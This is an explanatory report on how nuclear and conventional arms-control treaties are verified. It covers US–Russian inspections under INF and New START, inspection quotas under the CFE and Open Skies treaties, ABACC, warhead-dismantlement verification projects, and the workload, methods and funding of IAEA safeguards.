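The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the INF Treaty would cost the United States between $300 million and $520 million to set up and between $35 million and $75 million a year to run, in 1990 dollars. Monitoring the two factories accounted for $30 million to $50 million of the yearly cost, while all the short-notice visits accounted for only $2 million to $12 million. A visit to a Soviet base took ten Americans up to a week and cost roughly $22,000 to $115,000 in staff time and transport. Monitoring the Votkinsk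 factory took about 30 people at a time, and a new group flew in about every three weeks.

The United States spent $105 million to $110 million preparing the Magna site for Soviet inspectors, compared with $45 million to $50 million setting up its own inspectors at Votkinsk. Most of the difference came from about $100 million of work to stop Soviet inspectors from picking up communications unrelated to the treaty. The Soviet Union saved money by doing without an X-ray machine and by sending many inspectors on Aeroflot's commercial flights, though the flights gave the Americans more warning.

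For START, the office expected set-up costs of $410 million to $1.83 billion and yearly costs of $100 million to $390 million. These figures are less reliable because the negotiations were still under way, and the office assumed that each side would monitor four or five of the other's factories. But even the highest yearly figure was small compared with the $9 billion or more that the office expected the United States to save each year from START and the planned treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

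In a 2010 fact sheet, the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation called New START's verification system "simpler and less costly to implement than START". This is plausible because factory monitoring had been the most expensive routine check under START.

Inspections also needed a permanent staff. Harahan reports in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* that the On-Site Inspection Agency, which ran them for the United States, grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994. By then the agency was also working on treaties with many parties, so only part of this staff was needed for the bilateral checks.

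### Why two states could manage without an inspectorate

Reciprocity largely took the place of an inspectorate's authority. Each government knew that if it delayed inspectors or refused them access, its own inspectors could expect the same. Under New START the visits often came in pairs. Gottemoeller told reporters that "if the Russians declared an inspection, we'd be declaring an inspection" soon afterwards, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Routine also seems to have reduced suspicion. Gottemoeller writes that the first START inspections were formal and sometimes adversarial, but that the teams came to respect each other.

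The two sides also had similar forces, which helped. In 2022 the United States had 1,515 deployed warheads and Russia had 1,474, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*. Because they had the same limits and about as much to hide, each side gained roughly as much from an inspection as it gave up. The match didn't have to be exact, since the Soviet Union had opened about four times as many bases as the United States under the INF Treaty. But a state with 20 warheads would have less to gain from equal inspection rights, because a few visits could reveal most of its force.

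Each side could also check for itself much of what the other reported. If Russia reported that a bomber had moved, an American satellite might confirm it. Neither government needed an international body to establish the basic facts.

The two sides took their remaining disagreements to the Special Verification Commission, which was created by the INF Treaty and met in private. It spent much of its first 18 months on problems at Votkinsk and Magna. In December 1989 the two sides agreed that Soviet inspectors at Magna could treat loads as short as 3.25 metres as possible missile stages, down from 3.68 metres. Such commissions handle this kind of problem well because it is technical, both sides want the inspections to continue, and officials can give way in private without appearing weak.

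New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission, which usually met twice a year, faced harder disputes. In 2018 Russia complained that the way the United States had converted some submarine launchers and B-52H bombers left Russia unable to confirm that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The United States considered the conversions valid, and no neutral body could rule on the question. The INF Treaty ended in 2019 after years of talks failed to settle an American accusation that Russia's 9M729 missile violated the treaty.

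### When one side stops cooperating

Reciprocity also means that inspections stop for both sides when either one refuses. The two countries first paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They had completed 328 by then, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. Notifications continued, and their total rose from 21,727 in early 2021 to 23,609 by April 2022. The Federation judged that notifications and national technical means were adequate for the time being. That was reasonable for a short pause, but inspectors were no longer counting the warheads on individual missiles.

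The inspections never resumed. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet*, Russia blocked them in August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and in November postponed a meeting of the commission where the two sides could have discussed the dispute. The United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty in January 2023. In February Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, and by March Russia had stopped sending the treaty's notifications.

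The commission could do nothing about this without Russia. The United States could complain publicly or withhold its own cooperation, but neither step would get inspectors into Russian bases. New START ran without inspections for nearly six of its fifteen years.

Some monitoring continued. A separate 1988 agreement requires each side to announce tests of long-range missiles, and a US official said in 2023 that Washington expected those announcements to continue, as the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 27 No. 09* reported. Both sides still had their satellites. According to *After New START* (2026), US officials reported that Russia stayed below the treaty's limits until it expired. Their claim is easier to believe about launchers, which satellites can see, than about the number of warheads on each missile.

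The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer and said he wanted talks that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The offer would not by itself have brought inspectors back.

The two states' promise not to interfere with each other's satellites also ended with the treaty, as the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START treaty* points out. Analysts must also interpret satellite pictures without up-to-date declarations. They may see that a bomber has left its base, for example, but Russia no longer has to say where it has gone.

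In late September 2026 the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps to limit arsenals, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. It also set no timetable, and Putin said it would not force any country to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

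## Sharing inspections among a small group of states

A treaty between two states needs only one quota for routine inspections, because every inspection one side makes is an inspection the other receives. A treaty with three or more parties needs two. The passive quota is the number of inspections a state must accept each year, and the active quota is the number it may carry out. The passive quota limits how often the other parties can inspect a state, but they must then agree on who gets to use it.

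The largest practical example is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which the 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990. It limited each alliance to the same numbers of tanks, artillery pieces, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and combat helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. By the time it entered into force in 1992, the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had both dissolved, and the treaty soon had 30 parties.

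### How the CFE Treaty set its quotas

The two alliances disagreed about how to calculate the passive quotas. NATO wanted to base them on a country's area and the amount of equipment in it, while the Warsaw Pact preferred to count military units, depots and training camps. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cites independent estimates that NATO's formula would have led to about 800 inspections a year in the East and 350 in the West.

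They settled on a percentage of each state's "objects of verification". An object is roughly a regiment, an air wing or a depot that holds the limited equipment. If two regiments share a base, inspecting both counts as two inspections.

The treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* changes the percentage over time. Romania is a simple case because it had no foreign forces on its soil. It declared 127 objects in February 1991, which would have given it these quotas:

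| Period | Share of objects | Romania's passive quota, rounded down | Challenge inspections within that quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 25 | 3 |
| Each of the next three years | 10% | 12 | 1 |
| Following 120 days | 20% | 25 | 3 |
| Each year after that | 15% | 19 | 4 |

A challenge inspection could cover any area of up to 65 square kilometres, declared or not, but the host could refuse it. Each challenge inspection also used up one of the ordinary inspections, so Romania would never have had to accept more than 19 inspections in a normal year.

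With 19 random inspections, any one Romanian regiment had about a 15 per cent chance of a visit, so inspectors would probably miss a single regiment with too many tanks. If five regiments had too many, the chance of visiting at least one would rise to 56 per cent. SIPRI concluded from official statements that the governments aimed to catch militarily significant violations and did not expect to keep track of every tank. This kind of sampling suits that aim, since a large violation would probably involve several units.

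The formula was weak because each state's own declaration determined its quota. During the negotiations, Soviet officials had spoken of about 1,500 objects, but their declaration at the signing listed only about 900. At 20 per cent, the lower count reduced the first round of inspections from 300 to about 180.

According to the official US history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the Soviet army had moved thousands of pieces of equipment east of the Urals before the signing, which was legal. It had also transferred some units to the naval infantry and coastal defence. Moscow argued that the treaty did not apply to those units, and the dispute took seven months to settle. If a state leaves a unit off its list under such a formula, inspectors cannot pick that unit and also get fewer visits to the rest.

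Two further rules governed who could use the quota. A state did not have to accept more than half of its inspections from any one state, and no state could inspect a member of its own group more than five times a year. The limit of five was needed because inspections by group members also counted against the quota. It was rather generous, since Romania's five former allies could together have made 25 inspections a year, more than its whole quota of 19. SIPRI points out that states were not allowed to inspect members of their own group just to keep others out, though this purpose would have been hard to prove.

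### How NATO divided its share

The treaty left each group to divide its own inspections. NATO did this through a committee in Brussels that decided by consensus. If each ally's share had matched its share of NATO's passive quota, the United States would have received 8 per cent. American planners had expected at least 20 per cent, and perhaps 50, because the United States had more money and experience than its allies. Most allies, however, wanted to use their own inspection rights. After what the Federation of American Scientists' history calls heated debate, the United States got 18 per cent, or 45 of NATO's 251 inspections in the first 120 days. Some small countries gave up inspections in return for places on American teams.

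The allies also had to keep their inspections from conflicting. Most countries did not have to admit more than two teams at a time, and no site could have more than one. The committee's staff therefore drew up a grid, with the Eastern countries along one side and three-day blocks along the other, and each ally signed up for a country and a block. Many wanted to inspect Russia and few wanted the smaller countries, so the staff had to negotiate. Each ally still chose which site to visit.

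NATO members agreed not to inspect each other, which reduced the number of relations to manage. Of the 870 possible relations among 30 parties, only 448 are between the 16 NATO members and the 14 Eastern states.

The allies pooled their results in a database called VERITY, which held inspection reports and each country's declared forces. In November 1993 they offered access to the Eastern parties, and all but Armenia and Azerbaijan accepted. NATO had already begun inviting Eastern inspectors to join its teams as guests. A Ukrainian officer, for example, could join a German inspection of a third country. From the start of 1993 to June 1994, 83 of these mixed teams carried out inspections in Eastern Europe, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history, and Germany opened more than half of its inspections to guests.

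NATO's committee scheduled visits, trained inspectors and kept shared records, as an international inspectorate would. But it had no inspectors of its own and could not rule on whether a state had complied. Every European party needed a national verification agency or at least a military staff office, and the US command for these inspections had 112 authorised posts. The parties had carried out some 6,000 inspections by the end of 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*.

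### Dividing flights under the Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, lets its members fly unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras over each other's territory. No state can declare an area off limits. Each member must accept up to a set number of flights a year, called its passive quota. The quotas reflect each country's area, population and military, strategic and economic importance, according to the OSCE, the European security organisation that hosts the treaty's commission.

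The treaty's annex on *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances* gave the United States a passive quota of 42 flights a year. Russia and Belarus, which had formed a group and counted as one party, also got 42. Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine got 12 each, and Portugal only 2.

In the first distribution, no party had to accept more than 75 per cent of its quota, which set a limit of 31 flights over Russia and Belarus together. Eleven parties (counting Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as one) shared 28 flights over them, including 8 for the United States. Russia and Belarus received 26 flights over other countries, nearly as many as they had to accept.

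Flights were spread much less evenly among individual countries. The United States received only four, all by Russia and Belarus, because no other country had asked for any. Ukraine had to accept nine, the most that the 75 per cent rule allowed. A country's passive quota set the upper limit, but the number of flights it received depended on how much other countries wanted to fly over it.

Countries could also share a flight. The Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Distribution of active quotas for observation flights in the year 2005* lists three German flights over Russia and Belarus that year, one shared with France and another with Spain and Latvia. Any member could request copies of all the images from other members' flights, according to The Moscow Times' *The Open Skies Treaty*. This gave countries without satellites or suitable aircraft pictures they could not have taken themselves.

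But the commission had to agree on the distribution by consensus every year. Russia refused to allow flights within 10 kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, arguing that they were not parties to the treaty. Georgia responded in 2012 by suspending Russia's right to fly over its territory. The dispute eventually blocked agreement on the quotas for 2018, and none of the 34 members flew that year, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2021). In October 2018, the commission agreed on quotas for 2019 without resolving the dispute.

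### What happened when members left

The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. Russia could no longer fly over American territory, but America's allies could still fly over Russia and might pass their pictures to the United States. Russia asked the other members for a legally binding promise not to pass on pictures and to allow flights over US bases on their territory. Sixteen European states rejected this ultimatum, as Graef recounts in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, and Russia left in December 2021. Shared pictures had been one of the treaty's main attractions for smaller countries, but after the United States left, they gave Russia a reason to leave too.

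The treaty still has 32 members, and its commission must still review the flight quotas every year. But about a third of all flights had been over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members do not fly over each other. Canada had made more than half of its flights over those two countries. At the end of 2021 the remaining members had not agreed on quotas for 2022, and Belarus did not plan to conduct or receive any flights that year. The 32 members can still legally observe one another, but they cannot observe Russia, which most of them had joined the treaty to watch.

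The CFE Treaty broke down more slowly. Russia suspended it in December 2007 and stopped accepting inspections and sending detailed data. Russia had demanded that NATO members ratify a 1999 revision of the treaty, but they insisted that it first withdraw its forces from Georgia and Moldova. NATO members kept applying the treaty to Russia anyway for almost four years. In late 2011 they stopped, but continued to apply it to all the other parties, according to Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*.

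The CFE Treaty kept operating for nearly 16 years after Russia suspended it because its parties could suspend their obligations towards one state at a time. In 2023 Poland suspended the treaty towards Belarus, and Belarus then suspended it towards Poland and the Czech Republic. A treaty between two states cannot continue this way. When Russia suspended New START, the United States had no other party to inspect.

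But the inspections that continued were mostly of countries that caused little concern. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended the treaty altogether. Germany said its commitments had become "to a large extent unilateral obligations", according to notices in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. Belarus suspended the treaty completely in June 2024.

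Several NATO members said they would keep applying parts of the treaty with like-minded countries and carry out inspections outside it, partly to keep their inspectors in practice. In December 2025 Germany was still offering to do this and was maintaining its inspection staff, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025). Germany also intended to stay below its old treaty limits. These activities maintain inspectors' skills but cannot reveal a Russian build-up.

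### Two neighbours and a joint agency

Argentina and Brazil combined mutual inspection with a common body. Both had military governments until the 1980s, had enriched uranium outside full international safeguards, and had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1991 they agreed to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

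The agency has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro and a governing commission with two members from each country. Most of its inspectors work for the national nuclear authorities and join it for particular missions. It sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. Both countries report their nuclear material to the agency, which keeps the accounts and checks them against what the inspectors find.

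The IAEA also inspects these plants, under an agreement with the two countries and ABACC that has been in force since 1994. The two agencies coordinate their visits and can share equipment, which reduces the burden on the plants, but each has to reach its own conclusion.

With only two countries, a joint body does not reduce the number of inspecting relations, but it has other benefits. The inspectors are specialists from the neighbouring country, which has the strongest interest in finding a violation, but they work under common rules and report to an agency that both governments run. Other countries might suspect the two neighbours of covering for each other, and the IAEA's separate conclusion helps address that suspicion.

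However, the arrangement depended on favourable conditions. Argentina and Brazil had nuclear programmes of broadly similar size, neither had built a weapon, and their relations had been improving for several years before they let each other's inspectors in. Rivals with unequal arsenals would find the arrangement harder to copy.

### Mixed teams for dismantling warheads

The quotas in Europe covered tanks and aircraft, which almost any officer could safely inspect. Inspecting warheads is riskier, because an inspector who learns how one works could help another country build its own. *Multilateral verification* (Cliff and Keir, 2012) describes four ways to choose the verifiers. Nuclear-armed states could do the work alone, do it alone but report to other states, share it with states that have no nuclear weapons, or leave it entirely to those states.

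The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, was the first of three large projects on this problem. The United States, Russia and the IAEA studied how the agency could check plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons, even if the material's shape was still secret. They held nearly 200 meetings, drafted legal terms and developed measuring equipment with an information barrier, which hides the detailed readings and shows only whether an item passes.

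However, neither government placed any weapons material under the system, and the participants never published their full findings. The system would also have started with material already in storage, so it could have confirmed that a container held plutonium of the right kind, but not that the plutonium had come from a particular warhead.

In 2007 Britain and Norway began researching how to verify the dismantlement of nuclear warheads, the first time a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons had done such research together. In June 2009 they practised on a mock warhead in Norway. They swapped roles, with the Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and the British playing the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. An exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in late 2010 tested how much access a real weapons site could allow.

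The two countries developed procedures for managed access and a detector with an information barrier. Cliff and Keir conclude that, with the right preparation, it would be technically possible to include inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The main gap was at the start of the process. A detector can show that an object contains a certain radioactive material, but a dishonest host could put that material in a dummy and keep the real warhead. To rule this out, inspectors would need to follow the warhead from a missile or bomber base, or have a trusted measurement to compare it with.

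In 2014, the US government and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, launched the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which brought in more than 25 countries. The partnership divided the life of a warhead into 14 steps, from its removal from a missile or aircraft to the disposal of its parts, and worked out which checks each step would need. This partly filled the gap in the British and Norwegian work. In 2019 and 2022, France and Germany ran exercises in which an international team followed a mock warhead through dismantlement.

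The partnership has no authority to inspect any country's weapons. Russia and China attended as observers in its early years but did not become regular participants, so some of the states whose agreement matters most have not helped design the procedures. Following one warhead through all 14 steps also cannot show how many others a country has.

### Adding China, or all five nuclear powers

At the start of 2025, by public estimates, Russia and the United States each had more than 5,000 warheads, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. China had about 600, France 290 and Britain 225. A single limit high enough for the two largest arsenals would let China build many more weapons, while a limit at China's level would require Russia and the United States to give up most of theirs.

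The same inequality affects inspections. New START allowed 18 a year for about 35 Russian facilities. If China had 10 relevant facilities, the same quota would let inspectors visit each one almost twice a year. A quota proportional to the number of facilities, as in the CFE Treaty, would allow about five inspections. Even those could reach half of China's facilities in a year. Because China has relied partly on secrecy to protect its smaller force from attack, it might insist on fewer than five.

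Adding a third party also lets two states share what they learn about the other. Suppose that all three states must accept 18 inspections a year, and that none has to accept more than half of them from one other state. The United States could then make nine inspections in Russia, down from 18 under New START, and nine in China, and it would receive nine from each. If Russia and China shared their reports, each would have the results of up to 18 inspections of American forces, while the United States would have the results of only nine in each country. Russia and China might also have little interest in inspecting each other, and half of each country's quota would then go unused. Letting the United States make more inspections would fix this, but Russia and China would probably ask for more in return.

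Five parties can form 20 pairings of an inspecting and an inspected state. Britain, France and the United States are allies and might forgo inspecting each other, as NATO members did under the CFE Treaty. If Russia and China did the same, 12 pairings would remain. Dividing the five into two groups would make quotas easier to arrange, but the groups would have to last. The CFE Treaty kept its two groups after several Eastern members had joined NATO, and Russia gave this as one of its reasons for withdrawing.

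The five also differ in how much they can monitor on their own. Russia, China and the United States have large fleets of military satellites, while Britain depends heavily on American intelligence. Sharing images, as with those from the Open Skies flights, could reduce this difference, but each state would have to accept that pictures of its bases might reach all the other parties, and perhaps their allies.

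Governments have long disagreed about who should take part. The United States has pressed for talks that include China. China has argued that the two countries with by far the largest arsenals should reduce them first, and Russia has said that Britain and France should be included if China is. The dialogue that the three presidents promised in Shenzhen in November 2026 includes China but not Britain and France. There are no limits yet to verify with quotas or inspectors.

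## Running one inspectorate for almost every state

The European treaties divided inspections among national teams, while the IAEA uses its own staff to cover almost the whole world. By July 2026 it was applying safeguards in 192 states, according to Madden in *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*.

Most of these states have very little to inspect. In mid-2025 the agency had agreements in force with 191 states, and 99 of them had a protocol for countries with little or no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency therefore must decide how much effort to give each state while treating its members equally.

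### The yearly cycle

The agency inspects a country under a safeguards agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in the country. Three of these members had not brought one into force by mid-2025. The treaty's five nuclear-armed members only offer a list of civil facilities, from which the agency selects a few. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular facilities and materials.

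Under a comprehensive agreement, a state first reports all its nuclear material and describes the design of each plant. Inspectors compare the description with the building, because an extra pipe could later help someone remove material unnoticed. From then on, plant operators keep accounts for a national authority, which reports receipts, shipments and stocks to the IAEA. The agency depends heavily on these national authorities, and some have little experience. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA trained more than 350 people from 147 states.

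The accounts work like a shop's stocktaking. A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships 880 kg should have 120 kg left. If the staff find only 118 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen the missing plutonium, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be wrong. The agency routinely draws up such balances for plants that handle nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas. At a power reactor, inspectors can mostly count fuel assemblies instead.

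Seals and cameras used between stocktakings save inspectors from measuring everything again. In 2025 the agency verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors used to send many seals back to headquarters, but they can check a newer type on the spot. At some spent fuel stores, a laser curtain detects anyone who enters, so inspectors do not have to seal every cask. Many instruments send their data to the agency remotely. At seven Canadian facilities, software helps inspectors review the camera images.

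During a routine inspection, the inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, check the seals and measure some of the material. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also describes ad hoc inspections, which check a state's initial report and any changes since, and special inspections, which are for cases where the agency considers the state's information inadequate. The agency has hardly ever used special inspections.

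Inspectors also wipe surfaces to collect dust. According to Georgia Tech, a laboratory can measure the enrichment of a uranium particle smaller than a speck of dust, though the analysis takes days or weeks. If a state declares that a plant makes only reactor fuel but the plant's dust contains weapons-grade uranium, either the declaration is wrong or the particles came from elsewhere, perhaps on second-hand equipment. The agency has its own laboratories near Vienna and works with others in 13 countries, including China, Russia and the United States. It regularly compares the laboratories' results, which helps it notice when one is making errors.

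A group of specialists then evaluates the state as a whole by comparing its declarations with inspection results, trade data, satellite images and other open sources. The agency bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, up from 1,768 in 2023. Committees review the evaluations, and each year separate teams re-examine a selection of them.

The agency draws its conclusions once a year and reports them to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. For 2025, it drew the "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, for 75 states, the same number as for 2024. It was still evaluating another 63. These figures come from the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered when the Board discussed the report in June.

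### From a plant's stock to the number of visits

Two of the agency's standard measures largely determine how often inspectors need to visit. The significant quantity is roughly enough material for one bomb, and the timeliness goal is how soon the agency wants to detect the loss of that amount.

| Material | Significant quantity | Traditional timeliness goal | Visits a year to meet the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
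| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 month | 12 |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month | 12 |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 3 months | 4 |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year | 1 |

Suppose a store holds 100 kg of separated plutonium in 200 cans of half a kilogram each. This is 12.5 significant quantities, so inspectors must visit every month. If the same plutonium were still in spent fuel, four visits a year would be enough, because the state would first have to extract it from intensely radioactive material.

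The inspectors do not need to measure all 200 cans. Someone who wanted 8 kg would have to empty 16 of them. If the inspectors measure 26 cans at random, they have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one empty can. With twice as many cans, they would still visit 12 times a year but would have to measure about 53 cans each time. Someone could instead get 8 kg without emptying any can, by taking 40 grams from each. To detect this, inspectors measure a few cans much more precisely.

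Large processing plants are harder to check because measurement errors grow with the amount of material. Suppose the accounts have a standard error of 0.25 per cent of the year's throughput. At the plant that receives 900 kg a year, the standard error is about 2.25 kg, so the missing 2 kg would not be unusual. If the agency accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants a 95 per cent chance of noticing a real loss, the loss must be about 3.3 times the standard error, or 7.4 kg, which is just under one significant quantity.

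At a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year with the same accuracy, the smallest loss the agency could reliably detect would be about 66 kg, enough for eight bombs. With monthly accounts, the agency could detect a loss of about 5.5 kg in a single month, but someone who took 700 grams every month could stay within the measurement error each time. At such plants, the agency therefore needs cameras, seals and instruments that track the material as it moves, as well as accounts.

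### Wider access and a lighter regime

The Board approved a model for the Additional Protocol in 1997, in response to Iraq's secret programme. A state that accepts the protocol must also declare things such as uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can take environmental samples in more places.

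The protocol gives inspectors "complementary access" to these additional places with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes only two hours'. They cannot search wherever they like. To enter a workshop that makes centrifuge parts, for example, the agency needs a reason, such as an inconsistency in the state's declarations. The agency used complementary access 183 times in 2018, up from 140 the year before, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The 2018 figure was about 6 per cent of the agency's 3,011 in-field verifications.

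By mid-2025, the protocol was in force in 144 states but not in 47 others with safeguards agreements. Accepting it can reduce routine inspections. Once the agency has reached the broader conclusion for a state, it has less reason to suspect that a hidden plant could process stolen material, so it can allow more time to detect a theft. For spent fuel, it can extend the timeliness goal from three months to a year.

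States with very little nuclear material can have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual procedures. The limits include about a kilogram of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Under the original version, the state did not have to send an initial report and the agency had no right to verify on site. This saved work but left the agency with almost no way to check that a state still qualified.

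In 2005 the Board adopted a revised small quantities protocol that restored the initial report and the right to inspect. States that have a nuclear facility or plan to build one cannot use it. By mid-2025, 86 states had the revised protocol and 13 still had the original. The agency no longer draws conclusions about those 13 because it has too little information. Saudi Arabia gave up its original protocol in 2024 and moved to full safeguards procedures.

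### What the inspectorate costs

The latest figures show how much work the agency does with a fairly small staff.

| Measure | Latest figure found | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities and other locations under safeguards | More than 1,300 | 2024 |
| In-field verifications | Nearly 3,000 | 2025 |
| Days in the field | 14,302 | 2023 |
| Nuclear material and environmental samples | Nearly 1,000 | 2025 |
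| Regular operating budget for verification | €171.4 million | 2026 |

The safeguards department has about 870 staff, according to an IAEA bulletin, and about 275 of them are inspectors who regularly travel. If those inspectors did all the fieldwork, each would spend around 50 days a year in the field. The verification budget comes to roughly €12,000 for each of those days, but it also pays for laboratories, equipment and the analysts who evaluate states.

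Between 2018 and 2022, the amount of nuclear material rose by 8 per cent, from 212,814 to 230,754 significant quantities, while the number of days inspectors spent in the field rose by only 3 per cent. Aparo, who heads the safeguards department, complained in *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification* that the budget had not kept up with the workload, but said that the department was coping through better procedures and new technology. These can replace some of the work, but inspectors still have to install cameras and visit new plants.

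Verification receives 39 per cent of the agency's regular operating budget, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Member states agreed to keep the 2026 budget at its 2025 level, without the 3.8 per cent increase that the agency had calculated it needed to cover rising prices. The agency listed about €51 million of verification work and equipment for 2026 that the regular budget did not cover. It planned to seek voluntary contributions, which let governments choose the projects they support.

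The United States and China together are due to pay 45 per cent of members' regular contributions, and both have increasingly paid late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). Overdue contributions stood at about €135 million in late 2025, according to a summary by AllMind. That is nearly a third of the €439 million that members owe for a year. In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that it would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless large payments arrived soon. Fixed contributions prevent free-riding only if members pay them, and an inspectorate with nearly 200 states to check can still depend on two members for much of its funding.

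### Equal treatment and planning by state

For a long time, the agency planned its inspections mainly by type of facility. If every power reactor gets four visits a year, a country with 50 reactors gets 200 visits and a country with one gets four, regardless of how much anyone suspects either country. Japan, Germany and Canada therefore took up much of the inspectors' time. The United States had the most power reactors, but as a nuclear-armed state it did not have to accept routine inspections at every one.

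Planning inspections by facility was predictable, and each state could see that others with the same kind of plant had the same obligations. But it gave the agency little reason to look beyond declared plants. A country with few declared plants received few inspections even if it had the skills to build a secret one.

During the 2000s the agency began to plan for each state as a whole. Its specialists work out the routes by which the state could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting declared plutonium, misusing a declared enrichment plant or building a secret one. They estimate whether each route would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. Faster routes and those that involve more sensitive material get higher detection goals. The specialists then choose inspections and other checks that would meet the goals, and decide how often to carry them out.

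If two countries have the same reactor but only one has an enrichment plant, the agency would concentrate on that plant, because the country could use it to make highly enriched uranium fairly quickly. The other country, if it buys all its fuel abroad, would first need to build a new facility. The agency might learn more there from satellite pictures and trade records than from another visit to the reactor.

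Russia led the objections to this approach from about 2012, with support from several developing countries. The critics worried that agency officials could use their own judgement to treat two states with similar facilities differently. Some also feared that Western intelligence services would influence which states the agency examined more closely. The critics argued that a uniform list of checks had protected states from this, and that member states had not properly approved the change.

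The agency replied with a longer explanation in 2014 and has since made the method more standardised. Experts from 13 countries, including Brazil, Russia and the United States, helped it design a model secret plant so it could estimate construction times the same way for every state. The IAEA bases its detection goals for a state on the state's technical capabilities, its safeguards agreement and the kind of conclusion the agency has drawn about it. It argues that this lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination".

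This answers the worry about arbitrary decisions better than the complaint about unequal treatment. States in the same position should now get the same goals. But a state that declines the Additional Protocol cannot receive the broader conclusion, and this affects its goals. The agency has a good reason for the difference, since it knows less about such a state, but the state can still fairly say that it is being penalised for refusing something it never had to accept.

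So far, the new method has shifted less inspection effort than either side might have expected. By mid-2025 the agency had applied it to 45 states. The expected number of visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them, and rose slightly for a few. However, all 45 already had the broader conclusion. The agency was still adapting the method for states without that conclusion, where a change in effort could matter more.

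### Chemical plants and nuclear tests

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects a much larger and more varied industry. Its 193 member states declare plants according to the chemicals made or used there. A few laboratories make small amounts of warfare agents for permitted purposes such as research. Other plants handle chemicals that have ordinary uses but are also ingredients for such agents, and a far larger group makes common organic chemicals with equipment that might be converted to make weapons. Nearly 5,000 sites are open to inspection, and before the pandemic the organisation carried out about 240 industry inspections a year.

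The Chemical Weapons Convention limits how much of this burden can fall on one country. For the less dangerous plants, a state has to accept at most three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to a total of 20 inspections. A state with 20 sites could therefore have a fifth of them inspected each year, while a state with 1,000 sites would have at most 2 per cent inspected. The limit protects large industries from constant visits, but it also makes any particular plant much less likely to be inspected in the countries with the most plants. These inspections normally last no more than a day, and the host gets five days' notice. The inspectors check that the plant matches its declaration and look for signs that it makes the most dangerous chemicals.

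The organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can do most of its work without visiting suspected sites. Its network is designed to have 337 facilities, of which 321 are monitoring stations and 16 are laboratories. Of the stations, 170 detect vibrations in the ground, 11 detect sound under water, 60 detect very low-pitched sound in the air and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. Most of the network already operates, although the treaty is not in force. Several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

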